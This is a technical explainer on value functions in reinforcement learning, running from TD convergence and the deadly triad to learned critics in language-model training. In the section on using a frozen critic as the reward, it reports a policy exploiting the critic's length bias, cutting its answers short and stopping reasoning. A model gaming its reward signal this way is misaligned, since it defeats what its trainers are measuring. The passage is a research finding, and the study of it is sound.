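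The robot experiments also don't directly measure the true values, which could be done in a simulator by restarting the robot many times from the same states. Doing this for 1-step targets, n-step targets, HQL and a random gate would show whether the methods that succeed more often have smaller value errors at the start of the task. Repeating it with worse recordings, and with information missing from the state, would show when the bias of longer targets outweighs their benefit. A one-step off-policy method that kept improving with more data on the 24-button puzzle, without shortening the horizon, would be strong evidence against Park's view.

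## Whether a neural network's value estimates can be trusted

The convergence results for TD learning hold when values are stored in a table, but nearly all large applications use a neural network. Networks trained with TD have still learned to play backgammon and Atari games well, so researchers disagree about how much the lack of a convergence guarantee matters.

### What changes when states share parameters

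A function with adjustable parameters θ takes a description of the state and outputs an estimate V(s). After each step, TD(0) changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + α δ_t ∇V(s_t)

where ∇V(s_t) lists how strongly each parameter affects the estimate for s_t. In a linear function, the designer describes each state by fixed numbers called features, and the estimate is a weighted sum of them, with θ as the weights. The gradient is then simply the list of features. A table is the special case in which every state has a feature of its own. In a neural network, training changes the features as well as the weights.

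Shared parameters let the agent estimate the values of states it has never visited, but the network may be unable to fit all the true values at once. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, including the one used to compute the target.

The running example shows the effect of the poor fit. Suppose the agent always tries at B, and the function must give A and B the same estimate, w. The true values are 7.56 and 8.40, and the agent visits both states equally often, so the best single estimate is their average, 7.98. Monte Carlo training converges to this number, while TD(0) converges to 7.69, where the average TD errors at A and B cancel. The root-mean-square error of TD(0)'s estimate is 0.51, compared with 0.42 for the best one, because the target for A uses an estimate for B that is too low.

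### A guarantee for linear functions

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997) proved that TD learning converges with any linear function approximator if the data come from following the policy being evaluated. It measured the distance between two sets of estimates by their average squared difference, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it.

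On average, a TD update computes new targets from the Bellman equation and moves the function towards the closest fit to those targets. Computing the targets multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most γ, because the rewards cancel, as they did for tables, and averaging over next states cannot increase the squared difference. This step requires on-policy data, because next states must occur with the same frequencies as current states. Fitting the function cannot increase the distance either, provided that the fit weights states by those same frequencies. Together, the two operations therefore have exactly one fixed point.

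The fixed point is not the best possible fit, but its error has a limit:

error of TD(0) ≤ error of the best fit / √(1 − γ²)

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) derives both this bound and the simpler, looser one with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, TD's error is at most 2.3 times the smallest error the features allow, and in the example it was 1.2 times. The bound rises to 7.1 times with γ = 0.99 and 22 times with γ = 0.999. For TD(λ), the bound tightens as λ rises, and at λ = 1, the Monte Carlo case, TD reaches the smallest error the features allow.

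The result applies to evaluating a fixed policy with fixed features, so it does not cover a network that learns its own features while the policy changes. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear function for which on-policy TD diverges. They concede that the function is somewhat contrived and call the example "a warning rather than a ban on all nonlinear function approximators".

### How estimates can grow without limit

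Even a linear function can fail with off-policy data. For example, suppose two states, C and D, have estimates w and 2w, so they share one parameter. The policy moves from C to D and back, and every reward is zero. Both true values are therefore zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

With γ = 0.9, the TD error on a move from C to D is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, the update multiplies w by 1.08. This raises the estimate for C, but it raises the estimate for D twice as much, so C's target rises faster than its estimate does. If w starts at 1 and the agent learns only from this move, w reaches 2.2 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred.

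A move from D back to C has the opposite effect. The TD error is 0.9w − 2w = −1.1w, and D's feature of 2 doubles the error's effect on w. An agent that follows the policy makes both moves equally often, so the decreases outweigh the increases and w shrinks to zero, as the 1997 theorem requires.

Now suppose the records come from an agent that moved from C to D only one time in five and otherwise stayed at C. Importance weights correct for its choice of action, but the records still contain five visits to C for each visit to D. The average change over those six visits is proportional to 5 × 0.8w − 2.2w = 1.8w, so w grows without limit. With small steps, this happens whenever the agent moved from C to D less than 36% of the time.

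Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three prevents the divergence in this example. If the values are stored in a table, raising the estimate for C doesn't change the estimate for D. If the targets are Monte Carlo returns, they are all zero, so w shrinks at each update. If the data is on-policy, D is updated often enough to correct the updates to C.

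Leemon Baird published the best-known example of divergence in 1995. It has seven states, and all rewards are zero. The estimate for each of the first six states is 2w_i + w_8, where w_i is a parameter used only for state i, and the estimate for the seventh is w_7 + 2w_8. The recorded policy visits all seven states equally often, while the policy being evaluated always goes to the seventh and stays there. The parameters diverge at any positive step size, although setting them all to zero would give the correct values. They diverge even when exact averages from a model replace the samples, so sampling noise is not the cause.

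### Target networks

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. DQN has all three parts of the triad because it trains a neural network with Q-learning on old experience stored in a replay buffer. To keep training stable, it computes the targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that is updated every 10,000 steps and stays fixed in between.

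A target network stops the target from moving with every update, but it does not remove the cause of the divergence. If the agent learns only from the move from C to D, the estimate for C settles at 1.8 times the old value of w. The program then copies this larger w into the target network, and the process repeats. After ten copies, w is 357 times its initial value. The growth now depends on how often the program copies the parameters, so the designer has more control over it. Between copies, training the network is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

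### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning adds an upward bias because its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose four actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error that is uniform between −1 and 1. The four errors divide this interval into five gaps with an average length of 0.4, so the largest error is 0.6 on average. The highest estimate is therefore too high by 0.6 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. For m actions, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for eighteen.

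The errors do not have to be random to cause overestimation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if the errors for m equally good actions add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). A network that fits some actions badly will therefore overestimate even in a game without randomness. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

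In practice the excess varies between states and actions, so the agent may prefer an action only because its estimate is less accurate.

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010 to remove this bias. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experience. To update Q₁, it uses Q₁ to choose the best next action and Q₂ to evaluate it:

target for Q₁ = r_t + γ Q₂(s_{t+1}, the action with the highest Q₁)

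In the example with four actions, the action chosen using Q₁ happens to have a high error in Q₁. Its error in Q₂ is independent and averages zero, so the bias disappears.

When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the value of the best one. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. With double estimates, the worse action has the higher Q₁ estimate a quarter of the time, so the Q₂ estimate of the chosen action averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too low.

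### What the Atari experiments measured

Van Hasselt and colleagues checked DQN's estimates by letting the trained agent play and comparing its predictions with the discounted rewards it collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose steeply during training while the scores fell.

To reduce DQN's overestimation, Double DQN picks the next action with the main network and evaluates it with the target network, so it needs no additional network. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score across games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, with settings that the DQN team had tuned for the original method. Results varied widely by game. The score in Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but in Centipede it fell from 63% to 21%. DQN had already played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating values.

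Double DQN only partly separates the two estimates, because its target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions that supply each other's targets, as in the 2010 method, but share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved performance in 47, and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

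They then separated the two functions further, which reduced overestimation but did not always improve the agent's performance. With two separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN fell to 23%. On a subset of 11 games, giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially reduced the scores. Reducing a critic's bias therefore does not necessarily make it better, since each function also needs enough data and useful features. Nagarajan and colleagues kept target networks and copied to them less often than the original DQN did, so this recent version of Q-learning still relies on the stabilising methods of 2015.

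Their method applies only to tasks with a limited set of separate actions. Robot-control methods such as TD3 and soft actor-critic usually train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates in the target. If the critics' errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the lower estimate is too low by 0.33 on average. Designers accept this underestimate because training a policy to maximise the critic's output pushes it towards any action whose value the critic overestimates.

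### Why a small training loss can mislead

A designer who cannot measure the true values might hope to judge a critic by its training loss. The Bellman error is the average residual at a state and action, meaning the expected gap between the estimate and its one-step target. With discounting, its relation to the value error Δ(s,a), the estimate minus the true value, is

Bellman error at (s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ × the expected Δ at the next state and action

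If every estimate is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01 everywhere, because the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the value errors are the same size, but the Bellman errors are about a hundred times larger on average. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the states the policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

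In a random environment, the usual loss does not measure the Bellman error, because the average squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. In the running example, the correct table has no Bellman error, but its average squared TD error at B is 2.55, the variance of the target. A program that minimized the total squared TD error over A and B would set A to 9.37 and B to 9.75, instead of the correct 7.56 and 8.40, which reduces the total from 2.55 to 1.25. TD(0) avoids this mistake because it treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the estimate for the current state. For an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error, the program would need two independent next states from the same starting point, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

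Sutton and Barto raise the more basic objection that data may not determine the Bellman error at all. In their example, the agent sees a start signal with reward 0 and then a series of identical wait signals. Each wait signal brings a reward of −1 except the last, which brings +1 and leads back to the start. The series has length k with probability 1/2^k.

Two different environments produce exactly these data. The first has a single waiting state, where a coin toss decides whether the reward is −1 or +1. The second has two waiting states that look the same to the agent, one that always gives −1 and one that always gives +1. If every value estimate is zero, the Bellman error in the first environment is zero, because the expected reward is zero in both states. In the second, the estimate differs from its target by 1 in each waiting state, so the mean squared Bellman error over the three states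 is 2/3. No amount of data can show whether the true error is 0 or 2/3.

The agent cannot observe the value error or the Bellman error, but it can still find the parameters that minimise the value error. The mean squared difference between estimates and observed returns equals the mean squared value error plus the variance of the returns. The parameters don't affect that variance, so minimising the squared difference also minimises the value error. The agent cannot always find the parameters that minimise the Bellman error, because these can differ between two environments that produce the same data.

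### An experiment on Bellman error and value error

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much the two errors differ in practice. They took trained policies for five simulated robots and used two methods to estimate the policies' values from recordings. The simulators and policies had no randomness, so the TD error and the Bellman error were identical. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation to minimise the squared error. Fitted Q-evaluation, like DQN, computes its targets from a fixed copy of the network and adjusts only the current estimate.

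The table shows the results for the humanoid robot. The noise level is both the probability that the recorded agent took a random action and the size of the random disturbance to its actions. The value error is given as a fraction of the average true value, so 0.63 means a typical error of 63%.

| Noise in the recordings | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
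|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (on-policy) | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation's squared Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on all five robots at every noise level above zero.

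Much of this failure comes from missing data. Suppose all true values are zero, and the recordings contain one move, with reward 0, from one state to another, but nothing about what happens afterwards. With γ = 0.9, estimates of 90 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation for that move. Residual minimisation can reach such solutions by changing the estimate for the second state, which no data constrain. Fitted Q-evaluation also needs an estimate for that state, but it gets one from the network's generalisation from similar states and cannot adjust it just to reduce the loss.

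The Bellman error can still help to monitor a single method's training on on-policy data. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method on such data, those with lower Bellman errors also tended to have lower value errors. But the Bellman error is a poor way to choose between methods, and the loss of fitted Q-evaluation is no better, even though that method itself worked well.

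### Two versions of the TD error

Even the size of a TD error is harder to interpret in a network than in a table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) compare two definitions of the TD error that researchers have used interchangeably. The explicit TD error is the target minus the current estimate. The implicit TD error is the change the update makes to the estimate, divided by the step size.

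In a table, the implicit and explicit errors are equal by construction. In a linear function with one sample per update, the implicit error is the explicit error multiplied by the sum of the squared features. In the example with C and D, the two errors are equal at C, but at D the implicit error is four times as large because D's feature is 2. With several samples per update, each sample also changes the estimates for the others. In a deep network, no simple formula relates the two errors. When Rojas and Lee trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout, the gap between them was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million, and it narrowed as learning stabilized.

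The difference between the explicit and implicit TD errors matters when an algorithm uses the TD error to calculate something else. For example, some methods for tasks that never end use it to keep a running estimate of the average reward. In Breakout, that estimate could diverge with the explicit error, and using the implicit error mitigated the problem. The experiments are small, with four to eight runs and one environment for each type of algorithm, and they don't show that either error makes the value estimates more accurate. The gap between the two errors measures how differently an update acts on a network and on a table, which is a reason to check formulas derived for tables before using them with networks.

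### Values for actions nobody tried

A network outputs a value for every action, including actions that never occur in its training data. In the running example, suppose every recorded agent settled for 7 at B. A network trained on these records might estimate that trying is worth 12. Q-learning would then set the value of B to 12 and the value of A to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. An agent that could act would try at B, receive 8.40 on average and correct the estimate. In offline learning, nothing corrects it, and taking the maximum favours actions whose values the network overestimates.

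Researchers have often blamed bootstrapping for this problem. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this explanation in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training pairs of Double DQN agents. In each pair, the active agent played the game, while the passive agent learned from the same data in the same order but never acted during training. The two networks differed only in their random starting parameters.

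Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally performed far worse than their active partners. After 100 million steps, the active and passive networks gave different actions the highest value in more than 75% of states on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually chose, but less similar for other actions, which were rare in the data. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

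Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive network on the active agent's targets, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own estimates. The additional overestimation disappeared, but most of the gap in performance remained in all but the easiest of the four games they examined. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not the main cause of the failure. The more likely cause is that the network generalised badly to actions that were rare in its data. In support of this, passive agents did better when the active agent took more random actions, which gave them more examples of these rare actions.

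The usual remedies make the agent pessimistic about actions the data do not cover. Some methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Others train several critics and use a low estimate when their estimates differ. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the loss that lowers the highest estimates in each state and raises the estimate for the recorded action.

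Pessimism can make the agent reject the better action. In the example, if a penalty reduces the estimate for trying from 12 to 6, the agent takes 7 instead. This avoids relying on an unsupported estimate, but trying is actually worth 8.40, so the agent gives up 1.40 at B. The right penalty depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Ostrovski and colleagues add that most theoretical guarantees for such methods cover only tables and linear functions.

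### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of learned value functions point out that the examples of divergence are artificial. Double DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, yet it trained stably on Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN had not. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation, rather than off-policy learning with a network as such, had caused the instability in those games. In a later study of the triad (2018), van Hasselt and other colleagues trained many variants of DQN on Atari games and found that estimates often rose to impossible levels for a time but rarely grew without limit.

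A critic can also be useful without being accurate, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. If the agent keeps acting, it collects data on the actions it overrates, which can correct the estimates. These arguments are strongest for games and simulators, where new experience is easy to collect. They are weaker for offline learning, where the agent can't collect new data, and they don't apply when the estimate itself must be accurate, for example when someone uses it to decide whether a robot is likely enough to succeed to be left unattended.

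In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) trained value networks with a classification loss instead of the usual squared error. Like the value network of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, their networks learn a probability for each of many intervals of return. They reported better results, especially with large networks, in tasks including Atari games, robot manipulation and chess.

Classification limits how strongly a single surprising target can change the network. The gradient of a squared error grows in proportion to the error, but the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each output score cannot exceed 1. The estimate also cannot leave the range of the intervals, so it cannot diverge to infinity, but an estimate that would otherwise have diverged may stay at the top of the range and still be wrong. Critics for language models often estimate a probability of success,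 which has a natural range of 0 to 1.

Target networks may be unnecessary too. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues trained a Q-network without a target network or a replay buffer. They used layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard size, and collected fresh data from many copies of the environment at once. The method was competitive with more complicated ones on Atari games and several other benchmarks. They also proved that TD learning with suitable normalisation and regularisation can converge when the data is off-policy.

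The example with C and D suggests why normalisation helps. The target moved away because D's feature was twice as large as C's. If the two states had feature vectors of equal length, an update on the move from C to D could not change D's estimate more than C's, and with γ below 1 the gap between C's estimate and its target would shrink. The experiments do not fully separate the effect of normalisation from that of fresh data, which keeps the training data close to the current policy. They therefore provide weaker evidence about learning from a fixed set of recordings.

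Both papers mainly report how well agents perform, which is indirect evidence of how accurate their value estimates are. The Atari researchers also checked accuracy directly by comparing predictions with the returns the agent then collected. This check can be used wherever the agent can safely act, but it covers only the actions the agent chooses, so a critic's estimates can match the returns for those actions and still be badly wrong for others.

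## When a learned critic helps in training language models

After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, most developers of open language models stopped training critics and switched to GRPO, which uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons these developers gave: training without a critic uses less memory and simpler code, and critics' value estimates are unreliable.

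Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he fully expected value functions to be used in future, "if not already". When Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer, Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that if a model works on an approach for a thousand steps and finds it unpromising, a value function could then discourage the decision to try that approach, long before the model proposes a solution.

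Sutskever also said that anything one can do with a value function, one can do without, "just more slowly". If he is right, a critic is worth training only when it saves more computation than it uses. Theory supports his claim for a critic used only as a baseline, because such a critic leaves the expected gradient unchanged and more samples can replace it, but theory does not establish how many more are needed.

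### Why critics failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance studied PPO on mathematics problems that need a long chain of thought (CoT). Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced this to two common practices.

Developers often started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network tends to give an unfinished answer a low score just because it is unfinished. Its estimates so rise as the answer gets longer, and the TD errors are positive even when the model has made no progress. With λ = 0.95, a token's advantage includes roughly the next 20 of these errors. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had higher advantages and concluded that this bias taught the model to write shorter answers.

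Developers also used λ = 0.95 to calculate the critic's training targets. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in a target falls by 5% for each token further back. The weight is 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end and practically zero a thousand tokens before it. The targets for early tokens therefore consist almost entirely of the critic's own estimates for later tokens. Repeated updates can still pass information about the outcome back to early tokens, but each update moves it only a few dozen tokens back in a long answer, which has thousands.

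Their corrected method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic alone. A fixed policy generates answers, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards until its error stops falling. Joint training then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that every token's target is the final reward, and keeps λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages to limit noise. The score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0 with VC-PPO.

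That comparison shows how much damage a bad critic can do, but not that a good critic beats a group average, because the baseline was a failing PPO run. Yuan and colleagues also argue that using different values of λ adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation removes only the estimate for the current state, so errors in later estimates can still bias the gradient.

A fixed λ has another drawback, which an overlapping group of researchers addressed in *VAPO* (2025). With λ = 0.95, the outcome affects the first token of a 20-token answer but has almost no effect on the first token of a 2,000-token answer. Length-adaptive GAE therefore sets λ separately for each answer:

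λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. The weight of the outcome at the first token is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. With α = 0.5, this weight is 0.14, and λ is 0.998 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. A larger α makes the advantages depend more on the outcome and less on the critic. The weight is 0.00005 with α = 0.1 and 0.51 with α = 1.5.

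### Repairing the critic one step at a time

VAPO combined many changes, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, started from a standard PPO recipe and changed one component at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound recipe should reach nearly 100% on such a small set, so a failure suggests a problem with the training method rather than a limit of the model's ability. They used AIME 2025 to check whether the model also improved on new problems.

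With λ = 1, PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed, although the critic served only as a baseline. The cause was PPO's limit on each update, which applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. A 20% limit allows a token's probability to rise from 0.001 to 0.0012, or from 0.8 to 0.96. When Qi and colleagues limited the absolute change in probability instead, training became stable. It became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where errors in the critic's later estimates enter the advantages. Qi and colleagues therefore used this setting to test their changes to the critic.

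An ordinary critic can output any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1. In the test, its estimates went far outside that range. Qi and colleagues passed the output z through a function that keeps it inside:

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

This removed the extreme estimates, and the training reward approached 1.

They then replaced the critic's bootstrapped targets with the final outcomes, as VC-PPO does, which made training more stable and faster. This step also showed that explained variance, which developers often use to monitor a critic, can be misleading. Explained variance is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its targets. It is 1 for a critic that predicts every target exactly and 0 for one that gives every partial answer the same estimate. With bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached 1 while the policy's training was still unstable.

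For example, suppose half of all answers succeed regardless of how they begin, so the correct estimate is always 0.5. A bad critic gives 0.2 to half of the beginnings and 0.8 to the others. Its explained variance is close to 1 if its targets are almost entirely its own earlier estimates, but −0.36 if measured against the actual outcomes. A correct critic, which always gives 0.5, scores 0 against the outcomes because the beginnings contain no information about them, so a low score does not prove that a critic is bad either.

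Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the policy already solves almost every problem, and the remaining advantages are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Rescaling makes this noise fifty times larger just when the updates should be getting smaller. Without rescaling, the model reached a similar training reward and did better on AIME.

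Because only the training process uses the critic, designers can give it information the policy does not receive. Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answer. Without it, a critic may have to solve the problem to tell whether a partial solution is on the right track. The reference answer exists before the policy writes anything, so it cannot depend on which token the policy chooses, and the proof that a baseline adds no bias still holds. This privileged critic learned faster and explained more of the variance. In the small test, however, the AIME score peaked earlier and then fell, a sign of overfitting.

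In the last step, without the privileged information, they compared three ways of setting the policy's λ. Fixing λ at 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but the AIME score later dropped. Setting λ to 1 avoided the drop but slowed learning. Length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

Qi and colleagues tested the recipe on about 40,000 problems and on two models with 30 billion parameters. They compared it with Dr. GRPO, which used the same number of answers per iteration but 16 per prompt instead of one. The critic did better with the small model and one of the larger ones, and about as well with the other. On the larger set of problems, giving the critic the reference answer also improved the AIME score. The comparison doesn't count the extra computation and memory the critic needs, which Qi and colleagues list as a limitation.

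A more accurate critic does not always produce a better policy. When a judge model scored open-ended answers by a written rubric, giving the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy. Wei and colleagues similarly found in mathematics that a critic with the reference solution explained 97% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, compared with 53% for one without it, yet the policies' validation scores differed by at most 0.9 points. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer. The reference helped mainly at the end, when the critic could compare a nearly complete answer with it but the policy had few decisions left to make.

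### Critics that reason before they estimate

An ordinary critic calculates its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this limits its accuracy. They cite theoretical results that some value functions require long chains of dependent calculations, which a transformer probably cannot do in one pass but can do if it writes down intermediate steps. These results concern worst cases and do not prove that ordinary mathematics answers are among them, so the experiments matter more.

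Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed policy, repeating the training ten times for each size. They measured the true value of a partial answer by letting the policy continue from it several times and averaging the rewards. The ordinary critics were about equally inaccurate at every size, and their accuracy varied considerably between repetitions.

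Their generative critic writes a short analysis of the partial answer and then estimates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. In training, the critic receives a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the outcome and v is its estimate rescaled to between 0 and 1, so it is trained to minimise squared error, as an ordinary critic is. Generative critics had lower errors as size increased, and lower errors than ordinary critics at every size.

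| Test | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, same kind of problems as in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Picks the better of 2 continuations | 60% | 71% |
| Picks the best of 8 continuations | 20% | 33% |

The last two rows matter most for training a policy, because training depends on the difference in value between alternatives. Guessing would give 50% and 12.5% on these rows, so even the generative critic often ranked continuations wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5, without special training, had a squared error of 0.129, although its prompt described the policy. The trained critic, a much weaker model in general, had an error of 0.051, so being able to solve a problem is not enough to predict how often a particular model will solve it.

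Shan and colleagues then trained a policy with 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Compared with GRPO, the generative critic raised accuracy by 3.5 points on AIME 2024 but lowered it by one point on AIME 2025. Each iteration also required about 2.1 times as much computation as with an ordinary critic. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this, but comparing runs by training step does not show how well GRPO would have done with the same amount of computation.

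### A frozen critic as the only reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, used a critic's estimates as the reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic on mathematics with ordinary rewards, which required checking about 560,000 answers. They then froze the critic and continued training the model without checking any more answers. For the reward, they took the critic's estimate at the end of each answer, corrected it, and converted it to 0 or 1.

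Their measurements are relevant to DeepSeek's objection about partial answers. Given a correct and a wrong attempt at the same problem, the critic scored them almost the same near the start. After 1,024 tokens it ranked the correct attempt higher 60% of the time, and after 4,096 tokens, out of the policy's training limit of 5,120, it did so 84% of the time. It did at least as well on attempts that had not yet reached an answer. At least in this setting, then, partial answers contain usable information about the outcome, although most of it arrives late.

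Using the critic as a reward is riskier than using it as a baseline, because errors in the reward change what the policy learns. This critic gave longer answers lower estimates, even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. When Li and colleagues used the raw estimate as the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and stopped reasoning.

They corrected the estimates for length using 512 checked answers. With the corrected estimate as the reward, the policy reached 29.2% on AIME 2026, compared with a peak of 25.0% for ordinary PPO, but it then exploited the remaining bias and lost the gain. Converting the estimate to 0 or 1 at a fixed threshold stabilized training, because raising an estimate further above the threshold no longer increased the reward.

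This version averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks after 300 steps, compared with 41.8% for PPO with checked answers. Li and colleagues describe the two as on a par, but the policy started at 40.0%, so PPO gained only 1.8 points. The version with the frozen critic gained 1.1 points, about 60% as much. These results come from a single checkpoint for each method. The difference might be larger at a stage of training where PPO improves the policy more.

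The frozen critic made each step 28% faster, not counting the time spent training it. It could also score answers cut off by the length limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the answers were unfinished, yet the policy did slightly better on validation than one trained by PPO with the same limit. A limit of 1,024 tokens was too short. Only 0.7% of answers finished, just 21% of those the critic accepted were correct, and validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

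Li and colleagues also give evidence that critics were not the main cause of unstable training. Their early runs failed when they updated the policy 2 to 16 times on each batch of answers, but became stable with one update per batch. Qi and colleagues had likewise stopped PPO from collapsing by changing the limit on policy updates, before they changed the critic.

### One answer per prompt

GRPO cannot calculate an advantage until every answer in a group is finished. This wastes time when a model works as an agent, writing code or using tools over many turns, because some attempts take far longer than others. In asynchronous training, the policy also keeps changing while the slowest attempt runs, so the finished attempts go out of date. A critic can supply an advantage as soon as each attempt ends.

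*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, SAO, on this advantage. SAO trains the critic to predict final outcomes and uses length-adaptive GAE for the policy. It updates the critic twice for each policy update so that the critic can keep up with the policy, and it freezes the critic's attention layers because they were the main source of instability. Text returned by a tool is not an action of the model, so SAO skips it when calculating advantages and connects the last token before it to the first token after it.

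In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, SAO and GRPO both used 128 attempts per update and the same rule for discarding outdated tokens. SAO scored about four points higher on each of four mathematics benchmarks, for example 97.3% against 93.5% on AIME 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO scored 27.0%. The two methods performed similarly for about the first 400 steps. Without the rule for outdated tokens, GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed after about 160 steps, so avoiding a critic did not prevent instability.

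Hou and colleagues report that SAO, which uses a critic, was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters released in 2026 by the Chinese company Z.AI. The two lead authors were interns there. Their published comparisons use the much smaller model, so the critic's contribution to GLM-5.2 is unknown. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1, all from 2025, as models trained without a critic.

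Training on single attempts makes the critic's quality more important, because there is no group average to use instead. Hou and colleagues found that the critic needed extensive pretraining. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up, treats the errors of a critic without such pretraining as the central problem.

### How batch size changes the comparison

SAO used 128 attempts per update, and *VAPO* used 512. Wei and colleagues point out that a comparison at one batch size may not hold at another. A larger batch averages away noise, GRPO's main weakness, but it cannot remove the bias that a critic's errors introduce when λ is below 1.

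They measured how closely each method's update points in the direction of the true policy gradient. Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 when the two point the same way. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the estimate from one attempt divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is approximately

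c / √(1 + ν/B)

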